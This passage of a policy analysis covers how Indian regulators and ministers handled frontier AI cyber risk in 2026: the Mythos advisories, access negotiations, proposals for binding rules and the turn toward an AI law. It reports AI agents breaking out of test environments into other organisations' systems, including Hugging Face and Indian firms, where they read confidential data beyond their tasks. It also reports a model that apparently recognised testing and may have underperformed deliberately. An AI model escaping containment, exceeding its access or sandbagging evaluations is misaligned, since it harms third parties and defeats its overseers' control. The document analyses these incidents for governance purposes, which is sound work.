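| 5 May | Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) | Patch software, test for flaws, monitor systems and check suppliers | 19 categories of securities business |
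| End of June (deadline) | RBI | Complete a gap assessment and an action plan with dates, approved by the board | Banks and other firms that the RBI regulates |

Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman and IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chaired the April meeting. Gujarat Samachar's *Nirmala Sitharaman chairs high-level meet on AI cyber risks* (2026) reported that bank chief executives attended, along with officials from the RBI, CERT-In and the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the country's main payment network. Sitharaman called the threat unprecedented. She asked the Indian Banks' Association to develop a joint response mechanism and wanted banks and CERT-In to share threat intelligence in real time. News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026) mentions no deadline or penalty.

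Banks had good reason to comply anyway. The government controls the public-sector banks, which held about 55 percent of commercial bank deposits in March 2026, based on figures in the Reserve Bank of India's *Chapter III* (2026), part of its Financial Stability Report. The chairman of the largest, State Bank of India, took charge of a panel to assess the risks from Mythos and develop countermeasures.

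CERT-In's advisory named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as well as Mythos, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags 'high-severity' AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). The warning therefore covered a class of models rather than one company's product. CERT-In later published a blueprint for dealing with vulnerabilities found by AI. Qualys' *CERT-In's AI Vulnerability Blueprint* (2026), a blog post by a security software vendor, says organisations are expected to fix flaws within 12 hours.

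SEBI gave the most detailed public instructions. Its *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) is addressed to everyone from stock exchanges and mutual funds to individual investment advisers. In a ten-point annexure, SEBI tells them to install the latest patches immediately, keep an inventory of their software, examine even low-priority security alerts and plan how to use AI to defend themselves. SEBI also set up a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai, to share intelligence and devise a common strategy, because a failure at one firm could spread through the market.

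Most of the annexure would be sound advice even without Mythos, and much of it restates SEBI's existing cyber security framework. The wording is milder on AI itself, where firms "may" include the capability of AI models among the scenarios they test.

The RBI's advisories are known mainly through press reports. *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026) attributes the June deadline to people familiar with the matter. It reports that firms had to compare their defences with the RBI's guidance, run AI-led tests and identify existing weaknesses. In early June, Deputy Governor Swaminathan J said the RBI was "fully prepared", although the deadline had not passed and firms were still identifying their weaknesses.

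### Frontier AI as a risk to financial stability

The RBI published its Financial Stability Report on 30 June. The report presents the collective view of India's financial regulators, so its treatment of frontier AI is more authoritative than one official's speech. Three of the hundred paragraphs in its chapter on regulation cover frontier AI.

The Reserve Bank distinguished the risk to individual institutions from the risk to the financial system. For a single institution, automated attacks are mainly an operational risk. They could interrupt services, expose confidential data, cause financial losses and drive customers away. The financial system is at risk because many institutions share the same weakness or rely on the same few suppliers. If a dozen banks run the same software, one flaw can affect all of them at once, and even a bank with excellent staff may be unable to make payments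 because the others can't.

The report's survey of financial institutions identified AI-enabled attacks as the most important near-term challenge, according to Telangana Today (2026). Outlook Money (2026) added that banks depend heavily on outside vendors for cyber security, so one supplier's failure could affect many banks.

The RBI called for comprehensive frameworks on cyber resilience, AI governance and outside suppliers, and expected the Financial Sector Cybersecurity Strategy to turn them into common standards. That strategy was still a draft, though an inter-ministerial group had been working on it since August 2025. The RBI wanted regulators to coordinate with CERT-In and the agency that protects critical infrastructure, but did not name the IndiaAI Safety Institute.

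The regulators' alarm was limited. The highlights in the Reserve Bank of India's *RBI releases the Financial Stability Report, June 2026* (2026) describe the financial system as resilient and do not mention frontier AI. The banks' stress tests modelled economic shocks. Still, the RBI's account of the risk differs in kind from the Guidelines' list of six risks, because the RBI described how a frontier model could cause widespread damage and it supervises the firms that would suffer it.

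### Why the regulators moved quickly and why Anthropic was out of reach

SEBI issued its circular four weeks after Anthropic's announcement. It could do so without new legislation because financial regulators license the firms they supervise and can order them to strengthen their defences. SEBI cited section 11(1) of its founding Act, which empowers it to protect investors and regulate the securities market. Like SEBI's circular, MeitY's March 2024 document was called an advisory, but it cited no provision that supported its permission requirement.

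The regulators also had institutions they could write to and penalise. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the RBI fined 99 institutions a total of ₹8.96 crore for breaking laws or its directions. The average fine was about ₹9 lakh (₹900,000), a small sum for a large bank, and the RBI did not link any of the fines to Mythos in its account of them. But a bank that ignores its regulator can expect further trouble, because it needs the regulator's goodwill for much of what it does.

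SEBI reached furthest up the supply chain when it told exchanges and depositories to make their approved software vendors assess the risks from AI tools that find flaws. Those vendors supply trading applications to Indian brokers and do not train frontier models. Anthropic is neither a bank nor a broker, so a financial regulator that wanted to reach it in the same way would need a regulated firm to be its customer. Even then, a condition in a bank's contract with Anthropic would not stop a criminal elsewhere from using the model against that bank.

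The most important safeguard was therefore Anthropic's decision to restrict the model, which no Indian agency had a say in or could have required. The defence think tank MP-IDSA observed in *The Making of a Mythos* that a private company was controlling access to a capability that affects critical systems worldwide, without a statute, treaty or formal means of accountability. The restriction was also breached on the day Anthropic announced the programme, when a small group gained unauthorised access through an outside vendor.

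Indian officials treated Mythos almost entirely as a tool that criminals or hostile states might use. MP-IDSA also noted reports that the model showed signs of knowing it was being tested in roughly 29 percent of transcripts, and may have deliberately underperformed. This is relevant to loss of control, but SEBI's circular and the RBI's three paragraphs do not discuss it. In September Sitharaman widened her warnings to include fraud, election interference and the manipulation of public opinion, which are also forms of misuse. The lawyer Prashant Mali told Chatterjee (2026), in *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents*, that India may not be building frontier models, "but India can certainly become the victim of one".

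CERT-In's later advisories suggest that its concerns had widened by the autumn. SEBI's online portal, *Cyber Suraksha*, lists one dated 16 October on AI agents that gain unauthorised access while under evaluation. Another, dated 5 November, covers escalating AI-driven attacks on financial firms by a group that CERT-In calls "Crafty Falcon".

### How India sought access to Mythos

Indian companies asked for the model almost immediately. Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026) reported that by 17 April Paytm's parent company, Razorpay and Pine Labs had all pressed Anthropic to let them test their own systems with it. A day earlier, an Anthropic executive had said that British financial institutions would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The National Payments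 Corporation of India also approached Anthropic and the US government, which had at first stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access, so Anthropic's consent alone was not enough.

In early June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations access to Mythos, including a few from India's government and private sector (Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*). Officials put the Indian number in single digits and did not name the organisations. *India secures early access to Anthropic's powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* reported that the large IT services companies were not on the list. Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services had already begun checking how well their software would withstand Mythos, and Infosys was looking to develop patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software (Bloomberg's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test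 for Financial Software Flaws* (2026)). If they were indeed left out, they probably ran these checks with other models.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, nearly 3 a.m. on Saturday in India. More than 100 trusted American companies and institutions regained access in less than two weeks, according to Business Standard. On 30 June Anthropic announced, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls.

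The order did not name Mythos Preview, the version used in Project Glasswing, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so it is unclear whether any of the Indian organisations lost access.

In July MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said India was still negotiating with the US government and Anthropic for access. This appears to conflict with the June reports. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic had admitted a few organisations while the Indian government was still seeking access for CERT-In. Krishnan spoke on the record, whereas the June accounts came from unnamed officials, so his remarks are better evidence of the Indian government's position. On 13 July he still described US export restrictions as a hurdle, although the June order was no longer in force. Joining the programme evidently involved a formal process with the US government that was still unresolved after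 the order ended.

Meanwhile, CERT-In had set up a "war room", an isolated environment where staff used other AI models to find and fix flaws. Krishnan called it a dry run for Mythos. According to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026), he said on 3 July that existing models could do 60 to 70 percent of the testing. Ten days later, *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) gave the same range for the share of Mythos's capabilities that these models offered. The two claims differ because the remaining tests could be the ones that matter most. Neither report explains where the figure came from.

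CERT-In had access to Mythos itself by early November, seven months after the announcement. MeitY sources said the agency would proceed slowly because "the cure should not be worse than the problem". Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that CERT-In would use limited datasets in an isolated environment and that Anthropic had not made the arrangement's details public.

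CERT-In can use the model to examine Indian software. This helps cyber defence, but it is not pre-release evaluation, and nothing reported about the arrangement gives India a right to examine Anthropic's next model before others can use it.

### Dependence on foreign providers

The June suspension showed that an Indian organisation could lose access to a frontier model overnight without having done anything wrong. A bank that had replaced part of its security team with a system built on Mythos 5 would have lost that protection for eighteen days, leaving its payment systems poorly guarded while attackers could still use any other capable model.

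The government first tried to get Claude models hosted in India. In May, officials were pressing Anthropic to do this, arguing that banks, telecom companies and critical infrastructure could not rely on AI run from abroad, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026). Local hosting would help because an organisation that asks a foreign-hosted model to look for flaws may have to reveal the design of its most sensitive systems. A senior executive at one fintech company told Kawale and Panda that firms were weighing this danger along with India's rules on keeping data in the country.

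It would not have prevented the June suspension, however, because the American order applied to people according to their nationality, wherever they were. An Indian engineer in Mumbai would have been barred from Mythos 5 even if the server had been in the same city.

MP-IDSA weighed several other ways to reduce the dependence. Buying foreign models and software is the fastest, but it is expensive, and India would keep access only as long as the seller and its government allowed it. India could also get Mythos's findings indirectly, because Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services are partners of Microsoft and Google, which belong to Project Glasswing, but Microsoft and Google would still decide what to pass on. Replacing foreign software with Indian software would give India the most control but take the longest. The defence ministry has been developing its own operating system, MayaOS, since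 2021 and has installed it on only a few of its systems.

The think tank judged that the best balance was to adapt Indian models, such as those from Sarvam and BharatGen, and fill the gaps with open-weight models from abroad. These models would be weaker than Mythos, but no foreign government could switch off a copy that CERT-In had already downloaded. Independent laboratories had also used cheaper public models to reproduce findings similar to Mythos's, though less accurately. This helps attackers as much as India's defenders, so Anthropic's restrictions could protect Indian banks only for a limited time.

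India wants Mythos for its own agencies, but it is also safer if few others have the model. An American rule that keeps Mythos from a criminal gang may also keep it from a payment company in Bengaluru. India could reasonably ask for clear criteria for admitting trusted foreign users, and for notice before a suspension, without asking for the model to be released to everyone.

Even with better access, Indian institutions would still have to repair the flaws the model finds. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack two months before the attack, but the affected Indian systems were outdated or unpatched. Indian banks have added layers of specialised software to central systems that are difficult to change, so a repair in one place can cause a fault in another. These conditions will make a 12-hour target hard to meet. MP-IDSA warned that a model like Mythos could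 find too many serious flaws for short-staffed institutions to handle, which is another reason for CERT-In to start slowly.

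## The debate over frontier rules after the 2026 AI agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at leading laboratories left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems, including Hugging Face's. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion the most severe activity of its kind by its models so far and attributed it mainly to a research model it used only internally. OpenAI first treated the intrusion as a security problem and later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", methods their developers did not intend, to solve hard tasks.

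Ravindran and Joshi wrote in September that Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta, like OpenAI, had had similar incidents, and that several laboratory heads had called for "pacing the frontier". The incidents renewed debate in many countries over whether frontier developers need binding rules. Four positions had emerged in India by late September, three weeks before Indians learned that AI agents had entered systems in their own country.

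### The government's case for carrying on

According to Business Standard, the government maintained that it had no reason to slow India's AI efforts, which focused on applications and models tailored to people's needs.

There is a good case against India pausing its own AI work. India trains no frontier models, so a pause would not remove any dangerous ones. A service that gives farming advice in Marathi has little in common with the unreleased model behind the Hugging Face intrusion. A pause would most hurt people with the fewest alternatives, such as patients in districts with few doctors. Slowing down could also make India more dependent on foreign providers, and the American order of June 2026 had just shown how suddenly Indians can lose access to them.

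But this is an argument against slowing India down, which the other three positions do not require. A government can build farming tools quickly and still make foreign developers report their accidents. Ministers also saw risks in advanced AI. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman warned about AI-enabled cyberattacks and fraud in the same month, and by October the IT minister was saying that the risks called for a law.

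### Binding rules on uses, voluntary rules on models

Chetan Mangalwedhe, head of TalentiFi-X, told Business Standard that India is "overwhelmingly a deployer of others' models, not a frontier trainer". He wanted binding rules where companies and public bodies use AI to make decisions about people, particularly in hiring, credit, insurance and public services. He would keep rules on the models voluntary for now.

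This approach uses the law where India can most easily apply it. If a bank's AI system wrongly refuses a woman a loan, she knows which bank refused her, the bank has an Indian licence, and a regulator can order it to reconsider. A blanket AI law, by contrast, could burden start-ups and global capability centres, the offices in India where multinational companies do much of their engineering and back-office work. Many of them use or build around foreign models whose training they cannot influence.

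Mangalwedhe also said his answer would change if an Indian laboratory trained a model at frontier scale, or if a system deployed in India caused systemic harm in an area such as credit, health or critical infrastructure. These conditions are more precise than the Guidelines' undefined test of a mature industry.

The two triggers would still not cover an agent that escaped from a test in California and did a great deal of damage in India, because it would be neither an Indian frontier model nor a system deployed in India. The second trigger also requires the harm to happen first, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

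### A regulator that could delay a release

Srinivas Padmanabhuni of the testing company AiEnsured told the same newspaper that frontier AI needs an independent regulator "with actual teeth". Under his proposal, the regulator could demand tests, investigate incidents, order companies to fix problems and delay the release of an unsafe model. Low-risk applications would remain under voluntary standards.

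Padmanabhuni accepted that industry bodies can agree on benchmarks and red-teaming standards, but objected that they cannot hold their own members to account and that, without authority, they become forums for coordination. The incidents lend some support to this argument. A company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to interpret an ambiguous test result favourably, and its competitors may be reluctant to press for a standard they could fail themselves. A regulator would not have these incentives. Padmanabhuni's company would probably gain business from compulsory testing, but that does not make his point about accountability wrong.

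A power to delay releases would be a more defensible version of the permission that MeitY demanded in March 2024 if Parliament created it and the regulator applied published tests. The regulator would also need people able to run those tests, and the IndiaAI Safety Institute has not yet shown publicly that it can evaluate a frontier model.

The power to delay releases would not have stopped OpenAI's research model from entering other organisations' systems, because the model had never been released. Padmanabhuni's other powers, to demand tests and investigate incidents, are more relevant, but they would have to apply while a company was still training and testing a model.

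Others wanted a law for broader reasons. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argued that India should borrow the EU AI Act's risk-based design, learn from Europe's difficulties with it, and build on India's own digital public infrastructure. He wanted the law to hold the state to the same standard as businesses. This matters because the Indian government is promoting AI in public services, and a regulator that answered to ministers might be slow to act against them.

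### System checks, tiered access and mandatory reporting

Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee that drafted the Guidelines, and Jayat Joshi made the fourth set of proposals. They blamed the incidents on unchecked training runs and asked for independent system checks, tiered access rules and mandatory incident reporting.

Ravindran and Joshi's diagnosis is partly economic. They asked why a laboratory was running such a powerful group of agents in an environment that could not contain it. They found both of the main public views limited, whether that the agents had "gone rogue" or that they had merely done what their training rewarded. Investors had funded frontier AI on the promise of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Ravindran and Joshi argued that this puts a laboratory under pressure to demonstrate new abilities even when its containment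 is inadequate. In their view, better training methods would not remove that pressure, so somebody outside the company has to check.

They also stressed how little the laboratory knew. By their account, it needed about two months and a disclosure by Hugging Face to get a full picture of what had happened. Testers often have to switch off a model's safeguards to measure its raw abilities, and in this case no other monitoring was in place while the safeguards were off.

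Each of the three proposals would help at a different stage. Outside experts could check a laboratory's containment before a risky test begins, which might have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion. Tiered access generally limits the most dangerous abilities to vetted users, as Anthropic did voluntarily with Claude Mythos Preview. This helps keep a model from criminals, but it would have made no difference to an internal model that no customer could use. Mandatory reporting comes too late to help the first victim of an incident, but it may help protect later ones.

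The proposals go further than the Guidelines that Ravindran's committee wrote, which left incident reporting largely voluntary. Ravindran and Joshi called India's guidelines "thoughtfully drawn up" but said the country still lacked experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect".

Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras, CeRAI, had already done some of the groundwork. Its *AI Incident Reporting V1* recommends classifying harms by type, severity, scope, source and pathway, with Indian conditions in mind. Source and pathway are the useful categories here because they would distinguish a hospital's faulty diagnostic tool from an agent that came from a laboratory abroad. Officials need to respond to the two differently.

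### Whether harm from a foreign laboratory can reach India

On 15 October India's cyber agency published strong evidence that accidents at foreign laboratories do not mostly stay abroad. This makes both the government's position and the deployment view less persuasive.

In an advisory rated "critical" for severity, CERT-In disclosed that AI models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation. The models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data and confidential material. None of the affected organisations had noticed. Several model providers had discovered all of the cases in internal reviews and reported them to CERT-In.

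CERT-In distinguished these cases from a criminal campaign that it found through its own investigations, and Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) drew the same distinction. In that campaign, financially motivated attackers used freely available AI hacking tools against Indian organisations. The tools cut the time between first entry and final damage from days to a few hours. Victims that had only partly repaired their systems suffered a second, larger attack within days.

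Ravindran and Joshi (2026), in *The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, observed that CERT-In's advisory did not identify any provider, model, victim or sector, or explain what had happened to the data. The providers were probably foreign, since the companies known to have had such incidents are based abroad, but the advisory does not confirm this. It also does not establish how serious the harm was. An agent that reads a company's customer records invades those customers' privacy, which is a much less serious harm than bringing down a power grid.

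Still, the cases show that a test that goes wrong can affect Indians who had nothing to do with it. They are also the nearest thing to loss of control that India has publicly reported on its own territory, because nobody had told the models to enter those systems. They demonstrate how an agent can reach India over the internet, but they are not evidence about other dangers, such as whether a model might help someone make a pathogen.

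Supporters of the government's position could reply that India should improve its own security. CERT-In found that the weaknesses behind all the recent agent incidents were conventional, and Indian organisations can fix those without any power over a foreign laboratory. This is the supporters' best argument, and much of CERT-In's work in 2026 has relied on it. It is incomplete because many Indian organisations have left known flaws unrepaired for years, and agents can search for such flaws much faster than people can. An organisation that did not notice the first intrusion will also have difficulty judging whether its repairs have worked.

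### Whether India could enforce rules

The four positions would require very different things of an Indian regulator. Rules on lending or hiring are the easiest to enforce, because the banks and employers are in India. A release delay is harder and could be enforced only in part. India could stop a company from selling a model to Indian customers, but the company could still train it and sell it elsewhere. India would need the company's consent, and probably the US government's support, to inspect containment at a laboratory in California.

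Mandatory reporting falls between these. A company can comply by sending CERT-In a report, which costs little and does not require handing over a model. Several providers have already made such disclosures voluntarily, so the practice is workable. How far Indian law could compel the others depends on CERT-In's powers and how much those companies want to keep their Indian customers.

The October cases also show why the duty to report would have to fall on developers. India's six-hour reporting rule does not help when the victim has not noticed the intrusion. As long as only victims must report, CERT-In will depend on developers to disclose this type of incident voluntarily.

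The companies told CERT-In about embarrassing failures without a legal threat, which could mean that voluntary cooperation works better than its critics expect. But officials don't know how many other incidents the companies missed, or found and didn't report. Ravindran and Joshi argued that a country in this position depends on "corporate good faith" for both detection and disclosure, and that this would be a poor security strategy even if every company disclosed every time.

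A reporting law would run into the same problem, since India would struggle to prove that a company had concealed an incident no victim had noticed. Outside investigators could help. Ravindran and Joshi described a case from early October in which independent researchers traced a group of agents that had made more than 2,600 attempts to collect data from a mapping service owned by Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The agents were reportedly part of an evaluation team's tests on Tencent's cloud platform. If researchers outside both companies could work that out, a well-staffed Indian agency might do the same for some intrusions in India. CERT-In's investigators found the criminal campaign by themselves. India therefore has a practical reason to pay for the permanent experts that Ravindran and Joshi want, whether or not Parliament passes a law.

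After the Mythos announcement, CERT-In addressed its instructions to the possible victims of an attack. In October it also asked AI developers, research laboratories and evaluation agencies to isolate their test systems at the network level. That is the right place to intervene, and Ravindran and Joshi gave the agency credit for it. But the request was made in an advisory, so it still depends on whether the laboratories are willing to follow it.

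Cooperation with the United States could achieve more than Indian law alone, because the US government has far more direct authority over most of these laboratories. *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026) described the two governments' response as an early test of whether they can manage frontier risk together. But India's long wait for access to Mythos suggests that cooperation can be slow even when both sides favour it.

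### What delay would cost a developing country

The evidence is thinner on the cost of delay, partly because people use the word for different things.

If delay means slowing down India's own applications, the government is right that the country could lose a lot for a small safety benefit. The analysts CNA consulted viewed India's priorities similarly.

If an Indian regulator held back one new foreign model for three months, the harm would be smaller, because people would keep using the previous model and lose only the improvement. A student preparing for an exam might barely notice. The delay would affect a software company in Bengaluru more if its foreign competitors had the new model. The harm could be greatest in cyber defence, where a delay like CERT-In's wait for Mythos would leave defenders with weaker tools.

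A country without its own frontier models faces a further danger. A developer that finds Indian rules troublesome might launch late in India or leave out some features, so a rule meant for a foreign laboratory would hurt Indian start-ups. This possibility is the strongest support for Mangalwedhe's concern for firms that build around foreign models. A power to block releases carries more of this risk than a duty to report accidents, because a company is unlikely to give up one of its largest markets to avoid some paperwork.

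Some laboratory leaders wanted frontier development to slow worldwide, which might suit India fairly well. If India's main task is to spread the use of AI, much of the benefit can come from existing models. Banks and hospitals would also have more time to repair their systems before stronger models arrived. But newer models may be cheaper and better at Indian languages, so judging by today's models may understate what poorer users would lose from a slowdown.

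Doing nothing can also cause harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure after the intrusion, according to Ravindran and Joshi. The company has skilled engineers, but a district hospital or a cooperative bank would find the same work much harder, and its patients or depositors would have to wait while it was done.

### The US accord and whether India should copy it

On 29 September, while Indians were debating these proposals, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six AI firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia took part in the White House meeting, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

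Under the accord, each company sets up its own safety controls, then submits them to internal and independent external reviews (Hindustan Times, *Self-policing, internal checks*, 2026). Company boards are also supposed to scrutinise the work. The accord is not legally binding (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering turning it into regulation.

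The outside audits are the most promising part, because the Seoul commitments left companies to judge themselves. Before the agents got out, an independent auditor might have asked OpenAI how it was containing its research model. How well the audits work will depend largely on who chooses the auditors, what they can see and whether they can publish what they find.

Indian industry experts responded within days, telling the news agency PTI that India should develop a framework suited to its own languages, scale and application-led industry instead of copying the American pact, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026). They wanted a commitment that included everyone with a stake in AI and dealt with risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. They disagreed about whether voluntary measures would be enough, which is also the main disagreement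 between Mangalwedhe and Padmanabhuni.

The experts were right that a copy would fit India badly. The accord covers controls inside companies that train frontier models, and India has no such company to sign it. India also has its own voluntary pact, the New Delhi commitments, which already deal with languages. *The door is open* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion article published before the accord, argued that India could set an example of inclusive AI governance for emerging economies.

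But a framework built around Indian languages and deepfakes would leave out the problem that prompted the debate. The language an agent's users speak does not affect whether a laboratory can contain the agent. India could develop its own rules for deployment and separately ask the accord's signatories to tell CERT-In when an audit or internal review finds that a model has entered Indian systems. Some providers already share such findings, so this would be a modest request.

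India would also need arrangements with companies outside the accord. The agents that tried to collect Alibaba's data were reportedly running on a Chinese company's cloud, and an American agreement would not have covered them. Even if Washington makes the accord binding, American officials would decide what counts as adequate containment, and they would not have to tell India when containment fails.

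## The government's turn towards an AI law in late 2026

Between June and October 2026 the government went from relying on existing law to promising a public consultation on a new one. Ministers and officials spoke mostly about deepfakes, harm to users, cyber security and skills. In December MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models as the consultation paper ran late. Until the government publishes the paper or a bill, it is unclear whether the law would bind companies that train frontier models abroad.

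### From a cyber security framework to a law on AI

At the New Delhi summit in February, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said India had to create "a new legal framework for cybersecurity" (Deccan Herald, 2026). By 10 June he was talking about AI itself, and exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a requirement for a new law" because the Information Technology Act dates from 2000, when the technology was very different. He was already discussing the subject with industry.

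Vaishnaw's stated reason for the change, in June, was the age of the Act. OpenAI did not disclose the Hugging Face intrusion until July, so public alarm about AI agents may have hastened the change but cannot have started it. Claude Mythos is a more likely early influence, since ministers had spent part of the spring preparing banks for it.

On 3 July, MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, said at a cyber security event, "We may need to make a new law". *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) reported that he thought existing law had coped with the first problems, such as deepfakes and effects on labour. He also discussed India's efforts to get access to Mythos that day. He said officials could prepare draft legislation, but he could not comment on when a law would come out (*Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary*, The Pioneer, 2026). Six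 days later, he said that consultations and drafting would begin, according to IAPP.

Later that month, Krishnan told NDTV Profit that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now "regulating access to certain frontier models". He cited this as evidence that opinion had changed, but did not propose that India do the same. Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) reports that Indian policymakers want a framework that addresses frontier risks, but this is the news agency's description of the policy. Krishnan himself said that India needs guardrails "that AI platforms must follow".

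The table separates the risks and aims in four of the statements.

| Date in 2026 | Statement | Deployment harms and social aims | Closest link to frontier risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July | Krishnan: India may need a new law | Deepfakes and labour | Further concerns about AI and cyber security, which he did not specify |
| 19 July (report) | Krishnan: AI platforms need guardrails | None specified | American limits on access to frontier models |
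| 8 October | Vaishnaw: a consultation paper within a month | Deepfakes, harm to users, psychological disorders, skills and inclusion | Cyber security |
| 23 October | Vaishnaw: the risks call for a law | Human safety in general | Human control of AI |

### The paper promised within a month

Vaishnaw announced the consultation paper on 8 October at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI. He said the paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI" (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*).

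He wanted the paper to focus on safety, specifically "safety related to AI use". That phrase ordinarily covers harms such as a chatbot worsening a teenager's eating disorder or a fake video misleading voters. It fits poorly with an unreleased model that escapes from a test, because no customer is using it. Deepfakes are the only danger he describes in any detail in IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) and The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). He said they were improving so quickly that people were finding it harder to tell them from genuine recordings.

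Cyber security is the item on his list most likely to involve frontier models. After Mythos, a paper on AI and cyber security could hardly leave out models that find unknown software flaws. But it could simply tell Indian organisations to defend themselves, as the financial regulators did, and propose no requirements for the developers.

Vaishnaw gave AI development as much prominence in the speech as risk. He said the government expected to need another 10,000 graphics processors and that its first tender would be for 5,000. He also described a system for approving firms and start-ups to bid for government AI projects. His ministry was thus trying to get more AI built and used while planning to regulate it.

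He had not yet committed to a statute. "Regulations" could also mean more rules under the IT Act, which the government can issue without a new Act of Parliament, as it did for deepfakes in February.

### A threshold without a definition

Vaishnaw removed most of that doubt at an NDTV conference on 23 October. Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026) reported him saying that AI's risks had crossed a "threshold" that calls for a law. The consultation paper was now due in the "coming weeks".

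Vaishnaw seems to have meant only that the time had come to legislate, and not to have been referring to a risk threshold of the kind in the Seoul commitments. EconoTimes noted that he did not explain what had prompted the change, and in his reported remarks he did not identify any ability or incident that had crossed a threshold.

Eight days earlier, CERT-In had disclosed that AI models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations, which may have influenced the government. Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a Telugu newspaper report, began with worldwide concern about models that break their restrictions and act in secret, and mentioned that the heads of AI companies were themselves asking for laws. This was the newspaper's own explanation, which it did not attribute to the minister.

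Vaishnaw did say that AI must always remain under human control. This is the closest he came to discussing loss of control in either October speech, but the principle is broad. It could require a bank employee to review a loan decision, or a laboratory to be able to stop an agent that has left its test environment. He also talked about the rapid spread of AI in banking, insurance and manufacturing, so he is at least as likely to have meant the first as the second.

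### Industry's responsibility and technical measures

Vaishnaw said on 8 October that "the industry has to take the primary responsibility." For frontier risk this is a reasonable starting point, because a developer knows more about its model than any government does, and only the developer can retrain it. But the statement leaves open how strict the rules would be, since a government could make companies pay for the harm they cause or ask them to write their own code of practice.

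"Industry" also includes companies with very different amounts of control over AI systems. A start-up in Pune that builds a tutoring app on a foreign model can restrict what the app does, but it cannot inspect the model's training or prevent an accident at the laboratory that made it. If the law put the main duty on the company that serves the customer, the start-up might be held responsible for risks that only the laboratory could reduce.

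Vaishnaw also argued that law alone cannot regulate AI, so India needs a "techno-legal" solution that combines legal duties with technical tools. For deepfakes, the law can require a platform to label synthetic video, while software attaches the label and looks for unlabelled fakes. The same approach would suit dangerous tests at a laboratory, where the law would require the laboratory to contain the model and network controls would keep it contained. The published accounts of the speech include no example involving such tests.

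Krishnan had described a related problem in July. Many providers of virtual private networks, which hide a user's location and traffic, serve Indians from abroad without registering in India. He said the government needed both technical and legal answers. A foreign AI developer with no office in India could pose the same problem.

The government can sometimes act through an intermediary. Krishnan said the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores after people misused them to remotely switch off battery-powered vehicles, including e-rickshaws. Such requests can limit the spread of an app, but they would do little about a model that people reach through a website and nothing about an agent attacking Indian systems from a server abroad.

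### Which countries should agree on evaluation

On 23 October Vaishnaw also urged the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on shared principles for evaluating AI. EconoTimes paraphrased this remark and did not name the countries, so it is unclear whether he counted India among them.

There is a good practical case for starting with a small group, because most frontier AI companies are in the United States and China. An agreement between the two countries on how to test for dangerous abilities would affect far more frontier models than an Indian rule could. India would benefit too, because its safety institute has not published an evaluation of a frontier model. However, "evaluating" might equally refer to accuracy, bias or performance in different languages, as it did in the New Delhi commitments.

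The proposal is hard to reconcile with what India said in Geneva three months earlier. According to *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026), the junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told a UN meeting on AI governance in July that the UN was the right place to build consensus, and asked for more help for developing countries to take part in writing the rules. The two positions are compatible if a few countries settle the technical tests and the UN handles wider principles. But governments outside the small group would then have to accept tests they had not helped to design, the kind of arrangement India objected to when it hosted its own summit.

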